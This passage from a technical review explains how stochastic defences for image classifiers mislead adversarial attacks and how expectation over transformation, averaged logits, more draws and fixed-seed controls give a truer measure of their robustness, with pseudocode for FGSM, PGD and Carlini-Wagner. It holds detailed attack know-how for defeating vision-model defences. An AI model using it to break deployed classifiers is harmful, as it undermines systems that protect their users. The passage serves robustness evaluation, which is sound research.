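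As the number of tries grew, robust accuracy fell for the random version but stayed constant for the fixed-seed version. The random version was less robust at every *n* tested, including *n* = 100, the value used in the original defence.

Taking a majority vote over more noisy copies should slow the decline but not stop it. If each copy gets the correct label with probability 0.6, a model that uses one copy per try is correct on all ten tries 0.6% of the time. A majority vote of 101 copies is correct about 98% of the time on a single try, about 81% of the time on all of ten tries, and only about 12% of the time on all of a hundred. With more copies the vote becomes almost deterministic, and the attacker gains very little by repeating the query.

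The fixed-seed version's accuracy is constant only against an attacker who resubmits exactly the same image. An attacker who changes the image between tries can still search for an error. Randomised smoothing normally comes with a certificate, a guarantee that no change within a certain distance alters the label. The certificate depends on fresh random noise, which a fixed seed does not provide, and Lucas and colleagues note that it no longer holds if the noise is fixed and the attacker knows it.

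## Why randomness misleads an attack, and how averaging repairs it

FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack were designed for networks that always give the same output for the same image. A stochastic model computes each gradient and each predicted label from a new random draw. An unchanged attack therefore partly follows noise in the gradient, and it can count an image as a success when the model misclassified it only by chance. The usual repair is to average over many draws, both when computing the gradient and when checking the result.

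### Noise in the FGSM gradient

FGSM keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so noise weakens the attack by flipping signs. Suppose one pixel's gradient is normally distributed across random draws, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. The mean is positive, so the attacker should brighten the pixel, but the gradient from a single draw is positive only 54% of the time. Averaging *K* draws divides the standard deviation by √*K*, which raises the chance of the right sign to Φ(0.1√*K*), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

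If every pixel has this ratio of mean to noise, 54% of the signs are right and 46% are wrong. In FGSM's linear approximation, a wrong sign lowers the average loss by as much as a right sign raises it, so the attack gets about 8% of the increase that the exact gradient would give.

| Draws averaged | Chance of the right sign | Share of the possible loss increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.62 | 25% |
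| 100 | 0.84 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 99.8% |

On a linear loss, FGSM using a gradient from one random draw and a budget of 8/255 would do no more damage than FGSM using the exact gradient and a budget of about 0.6/255. The model would look far more robust than it is, because every adversarial example would still exist.

These numbers are illustrative, but a ratio of a tenth is plausible. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* compares averaged gradients with the gradient for the random draw the model uses at test time, and reports a mean correlation of about 0.17. If the averaged gradients were exact, a mean gradient about 0.17 times as large as the noise would produce that correlation.

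Randomness harms PGD less than FGSM because PGD makes a new draw at every step, so steps in the correct direction cancel some of the wrong ones. If the pixel's mean gradient stayed at 0.1 for 100 steps of one draw each, and the pixel never reached the limit of the budget, it would end up on the correct side of its starting value about 76% of the time.

### Lucky draws in the Carlini-Wagner attack

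The Carlini-Wagner attack fails in two other ways, even with accurate gradients. Suppose the distance at which an image crosses into the wrong class varies from draw to draw, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

With κ = 0, the penalty falls to zero as soon as the wrong class has the highest score, and the distance term pulls the image back towards the original. The search therefore ends at the boundary of the last draw it used. An image at a distance of 1.0 is misclassified on only half of all fresh draws.

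The second failure comes from keeping the closest success. As in other iterative attacks, every check of the label is another chance of a lucky error. The table shows what happens if the search rests at one distance for 10,000 iterations:

| Distance | Chance of an error on one draw | Chance of at least one error in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | practically 100% |
| 0.8 | 2.3% | practically 100% |
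| 0.7 | 0.13% | practically 100% |
| 0.65 | 0.023% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 0.003% | 27% |

This also misdirects the search over *c*. With a fixed boundary at 1.0, a search that ended at 0.65 would fail, and the attack would raise *c*. Against a stochastic model, the attack probably records a success at 0.65 and lowers *c*, which moves the next search even closer to the original image. The process settles at a distance of about 0.62, where chance misclassifications become too rare to find.

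The same run can then make the model look less or more robust than it is, depending on what the tester reports. A distance of 0.62 understates the model's robustness, since its average boundary is at 1.0. But if the tester saves the image and classifies it again, the model is correct on more than 99.9% of fresh draws and looks almost perfectly robust.

### Evidence from real attacks

*Adaptive and Diverse Techniques for Generating Adversarial Examples* (Warren He, 2018) documented the problem with κ = 0. It tested a defence called region classification, which here took a majority vote over 100 noisy copies of the image. The ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on every image when run on the underlying network without noise. The vote then classified most of the adversarial images correctly, because the noise pushed them back across the decision boundary.

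The modified attack by He sums the Carlini-Wagner penalty over the image itself and 19 copies shifted in random directions at right angles to one another. It still uses κ = 0, but all 20 versions have to cross the boundary. The distortions below are converted to the L2 norm.

| Attack | MNIST accuracy | MNIST distortion | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | – | 93% | – |
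| Ordinary, κ = 0 | 95% | 2.0 | 71% | 0.18 |
| Summed over 20 copies | 1% | 4.4 | 5% | 0.25 |

The test used only 100 images per dataset, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. Region classification had some effect, since the successful attack needed about twice the distortion on MNIST and 37% more on CIFAR-10. Raising κ to 40 on the underlying network was a cruder option, which produced distortions of 6.0 on MNIST and 0.62 on CIFAR-10.

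Du and colleagues found that some successes of a fixed-budget attack depended on lucky draws. DiffAttack had reported that its attack on purification defences reduced the accuracy of a continuous diffusion defence on CIFAR-10 to 46.88%. Du and colleagues reran the attack and tested the defence again on the saved images. Accuracy was 55.49% with one fresh draw per image and 61.57% with the average of 50 draws. The two groups used different test images, which may explain part of the gap. Du and colleagues blame the practice of counting an attack as successful at the first misclassification. In an example they plot, the loss at that point is much lower than it later becomes, so the image has barely crossed the decision boundary.

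Randomness also misleads an attack that stops at its first success. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, tested a CIFAR-10 model that applies random changes such as blurring, cropping and noise to each image. AutoAttack usually stops working on an image once the model misclassifies it. Even with gradients averaged over ten draws, AutoAttack left the model with 61.1% accuracy, compared with 33.8% under PGD with averaged gradients and 29.9% under an attack built for the defence. A deterministic network trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.3%. AutoAttack alone would therefore have made the stochastic model look more robust than the deterministic network, although the two stronger attacks reduced its accuracy well below 45.3%.

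### Expectation over transformation

Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks the model's average behaviour instead of one draw. With *f*(*x*, Θ) for the model's scores on a random draw Θ, the attacker looks for the change that maximises the expected loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{\Theta}\big[L(f(x+\delta, \Theta), y)\big]$$

The gradient of this expectation is easy to estimate because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

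$$\nabla_x \mathbb{E}_{\Theta}\big[L(f(x,\Theta), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\Theta}\big[\nabla_x L(f(x,\Theta), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x L(f(x,\theta_k), y)$$

For example, if a model has two equally likely draws, and brightening a pixel changes the loss at a rate of 3 under one and −1 under the other, the average loss changes at a rate of 1. The attacker should brighten the pixel even though this lowers the loss on half of the draws.

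The exchange requires the distribution of Θ not to depend on the image. This holds for noise added to the pixels, but not for a defence that drops neurons based on their values. In that case, the average gradient is only an approximation, because it leaves out the image's influence on which neurons are dropped.

For each gradient, the attacks below average the logits over *K* random draws and then compute the loss. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses another *M* draws to confirm each success.

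```
average_logits(x, K):
    make K new draws θ_1, ..., θ_K
    return (f(x, θ_1) + ... + f(x, θ_K)) / K

FGSM:
    g ← gradient of L(average_logits(x, K), y) with respect to x
    x' ← x + ε · sign(g), clipped to the range 0 to 1

PGD:
    x' ← a random valid image within ε of x
    repeat T times:
        g ← gradient of L(average_logits(x', K), y) with respect to x'
        x' ← x' + α · sign(g)
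        clip x' to within ε of x and to the range 0 to 1
    keep the final x'

Carlini-Wagner, target t, with κ > 0:
    lead(Z) = Z_t − the largest other logit in Z
    best ← none;  low ← 0;  high ← infinity;  c ← 0.001
    repeat 20 times:
        w ← the value that reproduces x
        success ← false
        repeat 10,000 times:
            x' ← ½(tanh(w) + 1)
            Z ← average_logits(x', K)
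            if lead(Z) ≥ κ and lead(average_logits(x', M)) ≥ κ:
                success ← true
                if x' is closer to x than best:  best ← x'
            loss ← ‖x' − x‖² + c · max(−lead(Z), −κ)
            w ← w after one Adam step to lower the loss
        update low, high and c as in the original attack

All three:
    classify the saved image with new draws, using the model's own rule
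```

The last line matters because an image can also pass the check inside the Carlini-Wagner loop by chance. In the earlier illustration, averaging 100 draws per check reduces the spread of the boundary from 0.1 to 0.01. Over 10,000 checks, the smallest distance that passes by chance would then be about 0.96 instead of 0.62. A final test on draws that were not used to choose the image removes the remaining error from the measured accuracy.

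The right κ depends on how many draws the model averages for each prediction. Suppose the wrong class gains 10 logits per unit of distance, so that κ = 2 moves the image from a distance of 1.0 to 1.2. A model that predicts from one draw then misclassifies the image about 98% of the time, compared with 50% at κ = 0. If the model averages 100 draws, κ = 0.2 and a distance of 1.02 are enough for the same 98%, and a larger κ would only inflate the measured distortion.

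The same κ can also mean different things on different models, since some networks produce much larger logits than others. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Ge, Chau and colleagues, 2020) therefore recommends running the attack at several values of κ and comparing defences on adversarial examples with similar distortion.

Their own attack also checks its images on models that it didn't use to find them. They studied randomness in training, where an attacker knows the training procedure but not the finished network. The attack minimises the summed Carlini-Wagner loss of eight similar networks, then keeps an image only if it fools at least five of seven others. Images that passed this test were significantly more likely to fool the target network than images optimised only against the first eight.

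### Averaging losses or averaging logits

The formula for EOT averages the losses of separate draws, while the pseudocode computes one loss from the averaged logits. With cross-entropy, the two results can differ greatly. In the earlier example, "cat" leads "dog" by 5, −1 and −1 over three draws. The average lead is 1.0, so a model that averages logits still predicts "cat".

The cross-entropy gradient for each draw is proportional to the probability of the wrong class, which is 0.0067 for the first draw and 0.73 for each of the others. Averaging the losses gives each draw that already gives "dog" 109 times the weight of the one draw that keeps the averaged prediction at "cat", whereas averaging the logits first gives all three the same weight.

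Summing the Carlini-Wagner penalty over draws, as He did, has the opposite effect. With κ = 0, a draw already classified as "dog" adds nothing to the gradient, so the attack works only on the draws still classified as "cat". This suits an attack on a model that takes a vote, because the attacker must change the label on more draws and gains nothing from making the model more certain of "dog" on the others.

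Sitawarin and colleagues compared these choices on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with ten draws per step and a budget of 16/255. Their model averages probabilities. The table shows its accuracy under PGD:

| What the attack averages | Loss | 50 steps | 200 steps | 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | Cross-entropy | 82.3% | 73.4% | 71.7% |
| Probabilities | Cross-entropy | 82.4% | 71.1% | 65.1% |
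| Logits | Margin | 80.7% | 66.1% | 58.3% |

Averaging logits worked best even though the model averages probabilities. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that averaging logits avoids the vanishing gradients of softmax. They also found that the stronger attacks had less variable gradients.

The first row isn't a fair baseline, however. The model applies its transformations in a random order, and every attack except the one that averaged losses used the same order for all ten draws in a step. In a separate comparison, using the same order alone reduced accuracy under averaged losses from 70.8% to 51.4%. The gap between the second and third rows is better evidence for averaging logits, although the loss function also differs between them.

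Momentum helped even more. It averages the current gradient with those from earlier steps, which also smooths out noise. With the margin loss and a change to how gradients pass through the network, the attack reduced accuracy to 51% without momentum and to 6% with it.

### What averaging leaves unrepaired

Averaging reduces noise, but it doesn't correct a gradient that is wrong on every draw. Sitawarin and colleagues also attacked a version of BaRT, an earlier defence that applies a long random series of image transformations. They used EOT with two kinds of gradient. Exact gradients cut accuracy to 26%, while gradients from neural networks trained to imitate the transformations left it at 65%. A tester who saw only the second result might have thought the randomness made the model robust, when the attack was weak because its gradients were poorly approximated.

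An attacker using EOT also doesn't know which values the model will draw. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* describes EOT as a transfer attack because the attacker optimises against the average, while the model answers from a single draw. The low correlation of 0.17 shows how much stronger an attack could be if the attacker knew the draw in advance. But under the usual threat model the attacker can't have that knowledge, so the test is not flawed for withholding it.

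Some stochastic models have so little gradient noise that averaging doesn't strengthen the attack. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports that EOT was no stronger than ordinary PGD against its defence, and concludes that the ordinary gradients were already reliable. In *DRIFT*, by contrast, accuracy fell at every budget as the number of draws per step rose from 5 to 20. A tester has to try EOT to find out which case applies.

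### Stochastic activation pruning

Two of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018 had been tested without this kind of averaging. One of them, stochastic activation pruning, randomly sets some neurons in each layer to zero, with probabilities that depend on the size of their values, and scales up the rest to compensate. Its original evaluation used only single gradient steps. This is close to the worst case in the FGSM example, because the noise cannot cancel in a single step based on one draw.

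Athalye and colleagues used many steps and summed the gradients from ten draws at each step. The model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at ε = 0.031. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten, accuracy at ε = 0.031 was below 10%.

We can't attribute the whole collapse to averaging, because the attack also took more steps and fixed a numerical fault. The defence divided by numbers very close to zero, which made some gradients explode. The drop probabilities also depend on the image, so the averaged gradient was only approximate, but it was accurate enough for the attack to work.

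### Random resizing and padding

The second defence applies the random resizing and padding described earlier to ImageNet photographs of 299 by 299 pixels. In this version the new width ranges from 299 to 330 pixels, which gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position.

The paper tests three attacks: one on the network without the defence, one on a single fixed pattern, and one on a small fixed set of patterns. The strongest reduced accuracy to 32.8%, measured only on images that the network had originally classified correctly. The paper dismisses an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible" and adds that such an attack might not even converge.

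EOT draws a few new patterns at each step and doesn't need to run them all. The accuracy of the average depends on how many it draws and how much their gradients vary, not on how many patterns exist. Similarly, an opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a country of 100 million as for one of 10 million.

With EOT, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% at ε = 0.031. They chose a random target class for each image and required the attack to succeed on all ten draws, which it did for every image. They explain that the earlier attack had overfitted to its fixed set of patterns, so its adversarial examples failed on new patterns.

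A fixed set of random draws is sometimes enough. In He's attacks, the 19 random shifts also stayed the same throughout, for stability, and the resulting images still fooled a vote over 100 new copies. This may be because small pixel noise leaves the image in place, while resizing and padding move its contents to different pixels. Testing the saved images on fresh draws shows whether a fixed set was enough.

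## How many samples the attacker needs

Averaging over draws makes an attack on a stochastic model effective only if the attack uses enough draws. One draw per step is enough against some published defences, but thirty are probably far too few against others. The number needed depends mainly on how much the gradient varies between draws and on the number and size of the attack's steps.

### Two sets of draws

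The attacker computes a perturbation δ from one set of random draws, the attack samples, and the model classifies the perturbed image with a fresh set, the prediction samples. Däubener and Fischer start from this difference and work out exactly when the attack fails for a model whose scores are linear in the pixels.

Let *m* be the correct class's lead over some wrong class on the clean image, computed with the prediction samples, and let *g* be the direction that reduces this lead fastest, with its length equal to the rate of reduction. The attack changes the lead to

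$$m - \|g\|_2 \, \|\delta\|_2 \cos\alpha$$

where α is the angle between *g* and δ. An image that the model classified correctly before the attack therefore stays correct if and only if, for every wrong class,

$$\frac{m}{\|g\|_2 \cos\alpha} > \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{or} \quad \cos\alpha \le 0$$

For example, if the lead is 1 and *g* has length 2, an attack aimed straight along *g* needs a length of 0.5. At an angle of 60° it needs 1.0, and at 90° or more it never succeeds. A large lead and a short gradient protect deterministic models too. Randomness affects the angle, which the attacker can reduce by using more attack samples.

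Real networks aren't linear, but the condition predicted accuracy well for small perturbations on 100 images from FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST. A second version that allows for curvature was much looser, and the share of images it could guarantee fell to nearly zero as the perturbations grew.

Däubener and Fischer then attacked four stochastic networks on FashionMNIST and two on CIFAR-10, mostly with a single gradient step under the L2 norm. Accuracy fell as they raised the number of attack samples from 1 to 100, or to 1,000 in some tests. For several networks, most of the drop came with the first few samples. For example, with 30% dropout on CIFAR-10, using more than five samples made little difference. PGD with 100 steps reduced accuracy further, and using more samples per step made it stronger.

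They also gave random weights to the last layer of an adversarially trained network for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. With 1, 5 and 10 attack samples, accuracy fell from 48.0% to 45.0% and 43.9%, while the mean cosine of the angle rose from 0.20 to 0.26 and 0.27. The cosine would stay below 1 here even with perfect gradients, because the attack used the L∞ norm and a sign step doesn't point exactly along the gradient.

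The number of prediction samples mattered much less. The table shows accuracy against an attack that used 100 samples. The infinite mixture is a network that draws its weights from a learned distribution.

| Prediction samples | CIFAR-10, 60% dropout, clean | CIFAR-10, 60% dropout, attacked | FashionMNIST, infinite mixture, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.68% | 47.18% | 44.67% |
| 5 | 93.51% | 47.00% | 47.08% |
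| 10 | 93.60% | 47.01% | 47.23% |
| 100 | 93.69% | 47.02% | 47.96% |

Their explanation is that averaging more prediction samples brings *g* closer to the attack direction but also makes it shorter, and the two effects cancel. Suppose the average gradient has length 1, and each draw adds independent noise of length 5, spread over many pixels. An L2 attack of length 1 then has these approximate effects:

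| Attack samples | Prediction samples | Cosine | Length of *g* | Average fall in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 5.10 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.18 | 1.12 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.18 | 5.10 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.80 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| unlimited | 1 | 0.20 | 5.10 | 1.00 |
| unlimited | unlimited | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The cosine is the same with 1 attack sample and 100 prediction samples as with 100 attack samples and 1 prediction sample, but the attack does less than a quarter as much damage in the first case. The cosine alone is therefore a poor measure of robustness.

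The cancellation also applies only to the average lead. With few prediction samples, the lead varies around its average, so an image near the boundary may be classified correctly in one prediction and wrongly in the next. Du and colleagues found that this makes single-draw robustness estimates highly variable for purification defences. The dropout network probably stayed near 47% because its draws barely differed, with a standard deviation of only about 0.02 in the probability it gave the correct class.

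### Whether more samples can remove the effect

Däubener and Fischer conclude that more attack samples can reduce the advantage of randomness but never eliminate it. They argue that even with unlimited attack samples, the expected angle stays above zero because the model still makes random draws when it predicts.

This holds for a fixed number of prediction samples, but not in the limit. A model that averages over more and more draws becomes deterministic, and the angle disappears in the last row of the table.

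With one prediction sample, the attack in the fifth row lowers the average lead as much as any perturbation of that length can, even though the cosine is only 0.20. The remaining angle therefore doesn't mean that the attack is weak. A larger effect would require knowing the draw in advance. The random draw still affects each prediction, but it can make the model wrong as well as right.

### When one draw per step is enough

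Many stochastic defences can be attacked without explicit averaging over random draws. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* repeats attacks on five defences that earlier researchers had broken with EOT, but uses only one draw per step. The attack on random resizing and padding used 200 gradients per image instead of 30,000, and the attack on stochastic activation pruning used 500 instead of 5,000. Both still succeeded on every image. On the other three defences, the success rate was between 96.1% and 99.0%, compared with 100% with EOT.

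Gao and colleagues explain that an iterative attack already averages over its steps, though it may need more of them and a smaller step size. The step size matters because the budget limits how much earlier steps can still affect the result. In the earlier example, a pixel's gradient has the right sign on 54% of draws. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, eight wrong steps in a row move the pixel from one end of its range to the other and erase all earlier progress. In the long run, the pixel's average change is only 26% of the best possible change. Averaging ten draws per step raises this to 65%, but so does using one draw with a step of 0.5/255.

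Averaging gradients over several draws at each step becomes worthwhile when the defence is more random. Gao and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers protected by Gaussian noise, aiming for a chosen wrong class and using 1,000 gradients per image. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the attack succeeded on 40.3% of images using 100 steps of ten draws each, compared with 34.8% using 1,000 steps of one draw each. With a standard deviation of 0.25, PGD with one draw per step did well if it ran for enough steps.

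### Splitting a fixed budget

The cost of an attack is roughly the number of steps *T* times the number of draws per step *K*. Sitawarin and colleagues cite a standard result for smooth, convex problems: with a suitable step size, the error of gradient descent with noisy gradients is of the order of 1/*T* + σ/√*T*, where σ measures the noise. Averaging *K* draws divides σ by √*K*, which gives

$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{TK}}$$

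The second term depends only on the total number of gradients, while the first shrinks with more steps, so by this formula the attacker should spend the whole budget on steps. But attacks on neural networks aren't convex problems, and L∞ attacks take the sign of the gradient, which discards information that averaging would have kept. The result with strong Gaussian noise shows that ten draws per step can be better.

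It is therefore best to try several splits between steps and samples per step. With 1,000 gradients per image, a tester could compare 1,000 × 1, 200 × 5, 100 × 10 and 20 × 50 on a few hundred images, each with two or three step sizes, and keep the combination that leaves the lowest accuracy. Every combination needs enough steps to reach the limit of the perturbation budget.

The choice between more draws and more steps can depend on computing time. Draws within a step can run in parallel, but steps must run one after another, so extra draws may take little extra time on a large machine. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses five draws. Raising the number from one to five made its attack much stronger, but going from five to ten added little and took far longer because memory limits prevented parallel computation.

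### Why defenders can't simply add more randomness

Gao and colleagues argue that defenders face a trade-off if they try to make the attack impractical by adding noise until the attacker needs thousands of samples. The noise also lowers accuracy on clean images, so the defender trains the model to ignore it. But the more invariant the model becomes to the noise, the less the noise protects it.

They illustrate this with a classifier that sees a single number. The two classes are equally common and normally distributed, with means of −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier answers according to the sign. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1. Retraining moves the decision threshold to compensate for the shift, and a majority vote over many draws removes what is left of the noise. If the added number has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can move the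 input by 0.5, their formulas give these results:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Still correct under attack, of those correct before | Still correct under attack, of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random number added, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained, with majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness as in the third column, where the defence helps at first but stops helping as the model becomes invariant. In the last column, which counts all inputs, the random models never do better than the undefended one. The defence appears to help in the third column because the noise has already caused errors on many of the vulnerable inputs, and that column leaves those inputs out.

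They found the same trade-off on real images. They applied up to six of BaRT's random transformations to Imagenette and used a majority vote of 500 predictions. Training on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90% but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%.

### Random transformations and AutoAttack's random mode

Sitawarin and colleagues tried to build the strongest defence they could from random transformations, choosing from 33 types and tuning their settings automatically for robustness. They then designed an attack to deal with the variance of the gradient. It averages logits and uses the margin loss, as described earlier. It also halves the gradients that pass through the network's residual blocks, so that more of the signal comes through the skip connections, and combines six momentum terms with different memory lengths. On Imagenette, the defence kept 70.8%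 accuracy against ordinary EOT and 6.3% against the new attack.

AutoAttack has a random mode for stochastic models. It drops FAB and Square Attack, keeps APGD with cross-entropy and APGD with the difference of logits ratio, and averages each gradient over 20 draws. On the same Imagenette defence, it left 88.6% accuracy on fresh draws, barely below the clean accuracy of 89.0%. The standard mode with ten draws was a slightly stronger attack, leaving 85.5%. Even when a single misclassification at any point in the attack counts as breaking an image, accuracy was 83.8% under the random mode and 77.3% under the standard mode.

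A high score under the random mode is therefore weak evidence of robustness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that its stochastic CIFAR-10 model kept 76.10% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD with five draws per step and five restarts. The paper does not present the random mode's result as a worst case, because its tests with adversarial images from another network suggest that stronger attacks could lower accuracy further.

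On CIFAR-10, the random transformations gave real robustness, but less than adversarial training gave deterministic models:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Random transformations | 81.1% | 29.9% |
| Random transformations with adversarial training | 80.7% | 41.3% |
| Deterministic, method of Mądry and colleagues | 81.9% | 45.3% |
| Deterministic, TRADES (another form of adversarial training) | 81.3% | 46.9% |

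All four models have similar clean accuracy, which makes the comparison easier to interpret. The true gap may be larger, because attacks on the stochastic models are harder to run to completion. Sitawarin and colleagues report that even their attack needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy began to level off. The slow convergence also made adversarial training difficult, since they could run only 50 steps per training image.

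### Plotting accuracy until it levels off

No fixed number of draws suits every model, so a tester needs to show that the chosen number was enough. One way is to plot robust accuracy against the number of attack samples:

1. Fix the test images, the number of steps and the step size.
2. Run the attack with 1, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 draws per step, and save the final images.
3. Classify the saved images with fresh draws, using the model's own prediction rule each time.
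4. Keep doubling the number of draws until two doublings in a row change accuracy by less than a margin chosen in advance, such as one point.
5. Double the number of steps and check that the curve levels off at the same accuracy.

The curve of accuracy against number of draws has to use the same perturbation budget as the reported result, because a larger budget can require more draws. In *DRIFT*, going from 10 to 20 draws reduced accuracy by 1.06 points at 1/255 but by 6.34 points at 8/255. At 8/255, accuracy fell by about 19 points in total between 5 and 20 draws. The second doubling therefore reduced accuracy by about half as much as the first, but the curve was still far from flat.

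It is possible to estimate the number of draws before running the attack. If ρ is the average cosine between the gradients of two separate draws, and all gradients have similar lengths, the average of *K* draws has a cosine of about *c* with the true mean gradient when

$$K \approx \frac{c^2}{1-c^2} \cdot \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

*DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026) measured this cosine on CIFAR-10. Its defence adds Gaussian noise to the image and trains small extra modules inside an adversarially trained network. With the noise alone, ρ was 0.43, so about 6 draws would give a cosine of 0.9. With the trained modules, ρ was 0.00095, and the same cosine would take about 4,500 draws.

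They tested up to 30 draws per step, which by this formula gives a cosine of only about 0.17. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was 74.90% with 5 draws, 70.33% with 20 and 68.67% with 30. Accuracy was still falling at 30 draws and would probably fall much further with a larger attack.

Ye and colleagues then added a smoothing filter, after which accuracy fell only from 80.49% to 79.67% as the number of draws rose from 5 to 30. They interpret the flat curve as greater stability, but it probably levelled off because this version of PGD had reached its limit. Other attacks in the same paper lowered accuracy further. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 75.7%, and an attack that switched off the noise and ignored the filter when computing gradients reduced it to 75.8% without averaging.

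In 200-step attacks on Imagenette, Sitawarin and colleagues found that ordinary EOT left accuracy at 74.8%, 74.5% and 76.1% with 5, 10 and 20 draws, even though their best attack reduced accuracy to 6.3%. With averaged logits and the margin loss, accuracy kept falling as draws increased, from 70.7% to 66.6% and 62.5%. A flat curve shows that more draws won't help a particular attack, but a better loss or optimiser still might.

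### When every sample costs a query

An attacker without access to the model's weights must query the model for each sample. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, accept that randomness makes attacks harder in this setting, especially when the attacker can make only a few queries.

Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, propose a defence for this case. It multiplies all the logits by a new random number for each query, for example between 0.5 and 1,000. The label stays the same, but the scores change so much that the attacker can't easily tell whether a change to the image helped. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network with Square Attack at an L∞ budget of 0.05, averaging several queries for each score. For comparison, they also attacked a defence that adds slight noise to the input. The table shows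 the attack's success rates:

| Queries averaged | Random logit scaling | Input noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.3% | 56.8% |
| 5 | 41.2% | 77.4% |
| 10 | 42.5% | 82.7% |
| 25 | 75.7% | 97.0% |
| 50 | 70.1% | 92.8% |
| 100 | 73.2% | 83.7% |

Against input noise, the attack worked best when it averaged 25 samples per step. With a limit of 10,000 queries, that allows 400 steps, while averaging 100 samples allows only 100 steps, which is too few for the attack. The jump between 10 and 25 samples may partly reflect a different set-up, since the first three rows used 2,000 images and the others 1,000.

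Dashtbani and colleagues also show that raising the limit from 5,000 to 10,000 queries increased the success rate against logit scaling only from 44.5% to 46.2%. They take this as a sign of genuine robustness, but that attack did not average its queries. When the attack averaged 25 queries for each score, with the same limit, the success rate was 75.7%.

An attacker might not need to average over samples. In the threat model, the attacker sees the scaled logits, and the difference of logits ratio used in AutoAttack doesn't change when all the logits are multiplied by the same positive number. Using this ratio as the attack's objective should cancel the random factor with a single query.

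Averaging also doesn't remove a distortion that is the same every time. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a defence that adds a fixed bias to the scores the attacker sees. Extra queries reduce the variance but not the bias, so the attacker has to work out its pattern instead.

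## Whether the randomness itself adds robustness

Even if a stochastic model resists an attack that uses many draws, the result doesn't show why. Such a model usually differs from its deterministic baseline in three ways: it was trained with noise, it may average several draws before answering, and the attacker can't predict its next draw. Only the third requires fresh randomness at test time. If the robustness comes from the training or the averaging, a deterministic model could be just as robust and much easier to test.

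### Three controls

To separate the effects, we can attack modified versions of the same model. Here is an invented example in which the original model averages five draws:

| Version | Trained with noise | Draws averaged | Attacker can predict the answer | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | no | – | yes | 4% |
| Noise switched off at test time | yes | – | yes | 14% |
| Fixed seed | yes | 5 | yes | 30% |
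| Original stochastic model | yes | 5 | no | 31% |
| Averaged version | yes | 500 | almost always | 33% |

Training with noise adds 10 points here, and averaging five noisy copies adds another 16. Unpredictability adds 1 point, measured as the gap between the original model and its fixed-seed version. The averaged version provides a second check because its outputs hardly vary. If it stays robust, unpredictability can't be the main cause of the robustness.

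Each score is an upper bound on robustness, so the comparison is only as reliable as the weakest attack in it. The noise-free control also doesn't suit every model. A purification defence, for example, depends on the noise because its generative model was trained to clean noisy images.

With its predictions averaged over 150 random draws, the energy-based defence of Hill and colleagues kept 54.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack at 8/255, compared with 84.1% on clean images. Unpredictability can't explain much of that robustness, because averaging 150 draws gives nearly the same answer every time. But the attack used only an approximate gradient for the purification step, so the true accuracy under attack may be much lower.

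### The fixed-seed experiments

Lucas and colleagues compared three randomised CIFAR-10 defences with their fixed-seed versions under white-box PGD. They used each defence's published code and the PGD implementation from its original evaluation.

For randomised smoothing, the stochastic and deterministic versions had the same robust accuracy when they used about five or more noisy copies per answer. Lucas and colleagues attribute the robustness to averaging, but both versions used the same noise-trained network, and the researchers didn't test that network without adding noise to its inputs. Some of the robustness could therefore come from the training.

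The tested energy-based defence purifies one or more noisy copies of the image. Its random and fixed-seed versions behaved almost identically with one, two or five copies and at four perturbation budgets.

DiffPure, the diffusion defence, behaved differently. Lucas and colleagues also tested versions that cycled through a few fixed seeds:

| Noise used by DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| One fixed seed | 67% |
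| Two seeds in turn | 83% |
| Three seeds in turn | 88% |
| Fresh noise every time | 88% |

They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising, because one seed already gives 76% of it (67 out of 88 points), but this leaves the other 21 points unexplained.

### Two readings of the diffusion result

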